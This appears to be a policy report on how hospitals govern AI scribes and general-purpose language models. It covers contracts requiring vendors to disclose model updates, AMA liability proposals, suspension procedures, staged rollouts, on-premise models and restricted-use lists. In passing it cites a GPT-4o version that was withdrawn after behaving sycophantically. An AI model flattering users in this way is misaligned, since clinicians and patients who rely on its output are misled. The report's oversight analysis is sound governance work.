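American hospitals already pass duties down a chain of suppliers because federal privacy law requires it. A scribe vendor that handles patient data must sign an agreement with the hospital and bind its own subcontractors to the same restrictions. If a subcontractor loses patient data, it must tell the vendor within 60 days, and the vendor then has up to 60 days to tell the hospital. These rules don't require notice of a model update that corrupts the notes, since no data has leaked. But a hospital can ask for contracts that require each supplier to report model changes in the same way.

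Some clauses are easier for a vendor to honour than others.

| Clause | Can the vendor keep the promise by itself? |
| --- | --- |
| Put a version identifier on every draft | Yes, for the changes it makes or hears about |
| Use a pinned snapshot, and name the model and its host | Yes |
| Forward every notice from the developer or host within one working day | Yes, if they send one |
| Supply test results six weeks before a planned model change | Only if the developer gives enough warning |
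| Keep the old version available for a month after the switch | Only until the developer or host retires the model |
| Run hourly checks for a changed model and share the alerts | Only if the service returns the data that the checks need |
| Let the hospital test the product and share what it finds | Only as far as the developer's own terms permit testing |

When a promise depends on the developer, the hospital can ask the vendor for its best effort and a fallback. For example, if the vendor cannot get six weeks' warning of a change, it could agree to switch the hospital's riskiest clinics to the new model last. The hourly checks are the best value in the table, because Chauvin and colleagues put their cost at a few dollars a year or less and no other item can reveal a change the developer never announced.

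Public buyers in Europe can start from the updated model clauses for buying AI that a group of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, published in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to update its technical documentation when it substantially modifies the system. A hospital would still need to add terms on version identifiers and overlap between versions, because the drafters wrote the clauses for all kinds of public bodies.

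There is little evidence of what hospitals obtain, because most contracts are confidential. The evidence that exists, such as the missing version identifiers in Fox and colleagues' audit, is not encouraging. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that AI vendors may resist broad indemnity clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. Researchers could learn more from public hospitals, whose contracts are sometimes open to freedom-of-information requests. They could easily count how many of these contracts mention model changes, which would be more useful than another framework.

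A hospital's bargaining power will vary with its size. A large health system can threaten to switch thousands of doctors to a competitor. A hospital with 25 beds will probably have to accept the standard terms, unless it buys through a purchasing group that negotiates for many hospitals.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Liability affects what vendors disclose, because a company that may have to pay for a fault has more reason to look for it and warn people. In October and November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) set out how it wants responsibility divided. It released its issue brief on 29 October, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* Vaidya reports that in the brief, the AMA argues that doctors cannot be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when so much about the AI is outside their control. The AMA also criticizes the indemnity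 clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

Two weeks later the AMA went further, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors who used an AI product as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires staff to use a product that causes harm, the AMA would hold the organisation or the vendor responsible.

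None of this is law, and the AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from it. Bettelheim says hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because flaws in opaque systems are hard for a hospital to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring after approval that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group has a fair point about its own limits, but each proposal would leave the monitoring to someone else.

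Existing contracts can protect a vendor from liability. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That case does not bind courts in other states, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Axios that American courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. But a scribe vendor could use similar wording, and the doctor who signed a note would then be responsible for a fault that an update had introduced the night before.

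The AMA's proposal on required products should interest AI committees most. A hospital that has shortened its appointments because the AI scribe saves time has arguably made the scribe compulsory. If the proposal is adopted, that hospital could be liable for errors in a product even though it has no right to be told when the product changes. It would then have a strong reason to refuse any contract without version identifiers, because it could not otherwise show whether the vendor's update or the hospital's own note template caused an error.

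### Needs and sources

| Need | From law or official guidance | From published terms | What the contract still has to add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version identity | New identifiers for new versions of American medical devices. Nothing comparable for most scribes. | Names for model snapshots, visible to the vendor | **Gap:** an identifier for the whole served system, stored with each note |
| Notice | Device labelling after a change; updated documentation for European vendors; public reports on new frontier models in California | Retirement and default-version notices, sent to the account holder | **Gap:** forwarding to the hospital, and any notice of changes behind a fixed model name |
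| Behavioural evidence | Before-and-after tests for devices with an FDA-authorised plan; model cards for some built-in tools, while HTI-1 lasts; safety cases in England | General release notes and safety evaluations | **Gap:** before-and-after results on clinical notes |
| Overlap between versions | None | Old snapshots until they retire, for direct customers | **Gap:** hospital access to both versions of the finished product |

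## What can a committee do once it learns of a change?

A committee that learns of a harmful change usually needs to act before its next meeting. The drug committee at UCSF Health meets for 85 minutes once a month. Cleveland Clinic's *Keys to Developing a System-Wide Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee* describes quarterly meetings and drug reviews that take three to six months. The main AI committee at one health system also meets quarterly, according to TechTarget, although the smaller committees under it meet as often as weekly.

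Hosted models can get worse and recover between two committee meetings. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. A committee that meets every 30 days has a one in six chance of meeting during a given five-day period, and a quarterly committee has about a one in 18 chance. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes other AI features that companies withdrew within days of release. A monthly committee could easily vote on a fault that the developer has already removed, though notes written while the fault was present would still be in patients' records.

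A fault that lasts is worse. If it causes two harmful errors a day, it will cause 30 during the average 15-day wait for a monthly meeting.

The charter of Michigan Medicine's AI committee lets it "endorse or defer" a tool but does not mention suspending one already in use. The committee evidently has that power, since it switched off the Epic sepsis model in 2020. It can also hold extra meetings, but a doctor who found a dangerous fault at night could not tell from the charter whom to call.

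### Suspending a tool between meetings

Drug committees already handle urgent changes when a drug runs short. Ciccarello and colleagues accept that staff can't always get the committee's approval first, because shortages develop quickly. In those cases, staff make the change and the committee hears about it through a regular shortage update on its agenda. The committee also helps choose alternative drugs and set limits on who may receive the remaining stock. IT staff can then add alerts to the patient record or block orders for the scarce drug.

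An AI committee could use the same arrangement to suspend a tool. A clinician from the committee, or one acting as its deputy, would always be on call and could switch off a tool without asking anyone. This should not be the person who championed the tool. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that different people run and oversee a tool where possible. Someone in IT who can remove the scribe from doctors' screens also has to be on call, because the clinician's authority is of little use at 2 a.m. if only the vendor can turn the product off.

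The on-call clinician doesn't need proof of a fault to suspend an AI scribe. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) cites an estimate from Kaiser Permanente that a scribe saved doctors about one minute per visit. At that rate, doctors would lose about 33 hours a day if the hospital suspended a scribe that writes 2,000 notes a day. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a suspected fault is real, and that a real one would cause two harmful errors a day. Suspension would then prevent an average of one harmful error every two days, and doctors would lose about 67 hours in that time. I expect most hospitals would accept that for a few days while someone checks the notes, but not for six months.

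That sentence needs a rule behind it, so the committee should agree in advance what evidence justifies which response.

| What the on-call clinician learns | Response that day | What staff use meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doctor corrected one odd error before signing | Search recent notes for the same error | The scribe |
| Two doctors found the same dangerous error, such as a planned ECG recorded as done | Suspend the scribe in the affected clinics | Typed or dictated notes |
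| The vendor or developer reported a fault in a function the hospital uses | Suspend that function everywhere | Typed notes, or a backup scribe that runs on a different model |
| A test showed that the model had changed, but nobody has found harm | Run the fixed test set, and ask doctors to check allergies and doses | The scribe |

Restarting a tool should take more people than stopping it. At least two people should agree to the restart, and one of them should have read notes from the repaired version. The on-call clinician would tell the committee's chair about a suspension the same day, and every suspension would go on the next meeting's agenda. Someone also has to find the notes the tool has written since the change and alert the doctors who signed them.

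A hospital needs a substitute workflow ready before it has to suspend a tool, and Joyce and colleagues advise planning one before the tool is launched. A hospital could test it by switching off the scribe in one clinic for a morning. If the clinic can't cope, the on-call clinician will hesitate to suspend the scribe in an emergency, much as Baxter and the FDA hesitated to recall the rest of the heparin.

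### Keeping the old version or staging the new one

If the vendor gives notice of an update, the committee can ask to stay on the pinned snapshot until the developer retires it. Staff don't have to learn anything new, but patients remain exposed to faults that the new version fixes. Suppose the old version leaves an allergy out of 12 notes in every 1,000 and the new one leaves it out of 4. At 2,000 notes a day, a six-week delay means 672 more notes with a missing allergy. A committee that delays every update could do more harm than one that accepts them all. It may also face changes from several updates at once when the developer retires the snapshot, which makes the cause of a new fault harder to trace.

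A staged rollout exposes fewer patients to a new version at first. Griot and colleagues describe one at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Brussels hospital that runs its own model. The hospital gives each new version to a group of clinicians it calls champions, who try it in their real work for a period that depends on the size of the change. The hospital then releases or rejects the version.

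Suppose a hospital runs a two-week trial of a new AI scribe version with doctors who write 200 of the hospital's 2,000 daily notes. If one note in a thousand contains a harmful error, the trial would produce about three such errors, compared with 28 if every doctor had switched. But if staff report only one error in ten, there is about a 75% chance that nobody reports any of them. If one note in 20 contained an error, the trial would produce 140 errors and about 14 reports, so it would probably expose the problem.

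Volunteers may report more than other staff. In Saint-Luc's pilot, 28 physicians rated 5.8% of the eligible answers. After the hospital-wide launch, users rated fewer than 1%. A staged rollout also requires the vendor to run two versions at once, which it can't do if its product calls the model by an alias that the developer switches to a new version for everyone.

### Checking more or switching supplier

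A committee can order extra human checking quickly, but sustaining it takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes a note, checking 2,000 notes a day against their recordings would take 333 hours, the work of more than 40 full-time clinicians. Checking only allergies and doses, at 30 seconds a note, would take about 17 hours a day, or half the time the scribe saves at Kaiser's rate. Hospitals may overlook this staff time. *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots*, a Newswire press release about a survey, reports that only 13% of health system leaders said they often or always counted staff review time when calculating the return on AI.

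Joyce and colleagues also warn that reviewers can rely too heavily on AI output. A specific, temporary request, such as "check that the allergies are there", is more likely to work than a permanent reminder to be careful.

A hospital can also change supplier. CommonSpirit Health, an American system with 150 hospitals, dropped an AI scribe vendor that could not meet its requirements on patient data, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). CommonSpirit's 25-member committee made the decision while the contract was being renegotiated. Few hospitals have that much bargaining power, and switching mid-contract would cost more. The replacement also needs testing, and it may run on the same model as the old one.

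### Running a model on the hospital's own servers

A hospital can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where nobody outside the hospital can alter or retire the weights. The hospital also controls the system prompt, settings and serving software, so it can run an old version beside a new one and give both the same recorded consultation. Because it has direct access to the model's probabilities, it can also run the cheap tests for a changed model.

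Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, inside its patient record system. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 staff and students used it for 14,910 conversations, mostly to find or summarise information. The hospital records which version of the model produced each answer. Before an update, staff test the new model on medical exam questions and a set of the hospital's own tasks.

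The server cost $400,000, although the hospital also uses it for research and clinical coding. Griot and colleagues say that smaller models can do many of the same tasks on hardware costing less than $50,000. Hospitals in Japan also run models on internal servers to help with documentation, according to *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*.

The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, runs a version of Meta's Llama. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, estimate its cost at about €150 per million tokens, against €10 to €15 for text from a commercial cloud service. They appear to assume that the server writes one answer at a time. Saint-Luc's server can handle up to 50 requests at once, so a hospital with enough users could probably pay much less per token. Even at the Magdeburg price, writing 2,000 notes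 of 1,000 tokens each would cost €300 a day, which is little compared with the cost of 33 hours of doctors' time. The estimate leaves out maintenance, upgrades and security patches, and a hospital with 25 beds may have nobody who can do that work.

Freezing a model's weights does not stop the rest of the system from changing. One Saint-Luc physician found that the assistant had missed pathology results because the hospital's data connection had not indexed them correctly. A hospital could suddenly make its own assistant worse by changing such an index. Saint-Luc's searches of internal procedures still run on a Microsoft cloud service. A frozen model also lacks information about new drugs and revised guidelines unless the hospital supplies it.

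The hospital also takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency that its assistant was an in-house medical device, and the hospital has to meet the safety and quality requirements for such devices. If a new version is faulty, the hospital has to find and repair the fault itself.

Quality may also suffer. In Magdeburg, 34 of 91 survey respondents criticised the answers, and 12 of them mentioned false information such as invented references. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, the open-weight models tested on radiology reports did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat. That was one narrow task, and open-weight models keep improving, so a hospital should compare current models on its own work.

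### A restricted-use list for a general-purpose model

A committee can also limit what staff use a model for. Joyce and colleagues say that the team introducing a general-purpose tool should define its range of uses and assess its safety across that range. The list of permitted uses could follow the four kinds of drug restriction (by criteria, specialty service, place and a medical director's approval).

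| Use | Kind of restriction | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting a leaflet in plainer language | Criteria | Staff start from an approved leaflet and enter no patient details. A specialist compares the two texts before printing. |
| Drafting a discharge summary | Place | Staff use the model only inside the patient record, on wards where a pharmacist checks the list of medicines. |
| Answering a patient's message | Specialty service | Only clinics with trained reviewers may use drafts, and never for new symptoms or changes to treatment. |
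| Advising on a dose | Medical director's approval | Staff ask a pharmacist or use the hospital's dosing reference. The director may approve a supervised study. |

The leaflet has the lightest rule because a later update cannot change text that is already printed, and one careful check by a specialist protects every reader, although an error the specialist misses would reach them all. Dose advice has the strictest rule because a wrong answer can hurt someone within minutes, and the hospital already has sources that do not change without notice.

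The list limits harm even if nobody notices an update. Kaiser's limits on Vioxx similarly protected patients before most doctors knew that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update makes one dose in a hundred wrong and the hospital doesn't find out for 90 days. If staff ask the model for 50 doses a day, they will receive about 45 wrong ones over that period. If the list prevents nine in ten of those requests, they will receive four or five. If the model also drafts 40 discharge summaries a day, each with one dose, about 36 of them will contain a wrong dose. A pharmacist who catches three-quarters of those errors would miss about nine.

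When the committee learns of a change, it can tighten one rule without switching off the whole model. For example, if an update made replies to patients less reliable, the committee could require the medical director's approval for that use and keep the rule for leaflets the same.

### Unapproved uses

The list protects patients only if staff follow it. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 American healthcare professionals and administrators in December 2025, and 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work. Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) reports that 17% admitted using one. One in ten said they had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about unapproved rivals, but respondents may also be reluctant to admit breaking the rules.

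Many staff don't know the rules on AI. Only 29% of the care providers and 17% of the administrators in the survey were aware of their organisation's main AI policies. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 94% of respondents were unaware or unsure of the AI policy at the health system where they practised, though only 49 of 347 eligible trainees answered. A hospital could show the relevant rule on the tool's screen, where staff would see it when they needed it.

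A strict list could increase the risk. Half of the Wolters Kluwer respondents gave faster work as a reason for using unauthorised tools. If the hospital bans a popular use without offering an alternative, some staff will turn to a chatbot on their own phones. The hospital would have no record of what they asked, and the developer would choose which version of the model they used. Staff who used ChatGPT this way in April 2025 could have received the sycophantic GPT-4o. Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025) reports that NHS England wrote to health organisations in June 2025 telling them to stop using unregistered AI scribes. Such a warning is more likely to work if staff have an approved scribe to use instead.

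Rules are also hard to enforce in a chat window because it accepts any question. Before Saint-Luc built its assistant, physicians mostly asked for easier access to information, but in the pilot, a quarter of their conversations began with a request for possible diagnoses. Although the hospital had not forbidden such requests, they show how readily doctors use a search tool for advice.

A hospital could replace the open chat window with buttons for approved tasks, such as "simplify this leaflet", each with a fixed prompt. That would prevent many unapproved uses, but also some useful ones that nobody had thought of. A filter that blocked every mention of a dose would be too crude, because discharge summaries have to include doses.

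The hospital can also check how staff use the tool. Saint-Luc used software to sort conversations by purpose. Over about five months, it classified 1,643 as requests for help with clinical decisions, or roughly ten a day, which one person could read. But the software used only each conversation's first message and a generated title, so it would miss a conversation that began with a summary and ended with a question about a dose.

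NHS England requires scribe suppliers to build in safeguards that keep the output within the product's intended use. An update to the served system can weaken these safeguards too. The hospital's fixed test set should therefore include some forbidden requests, such as a question about a child's morphine dose, to check that the tool still refuses them.
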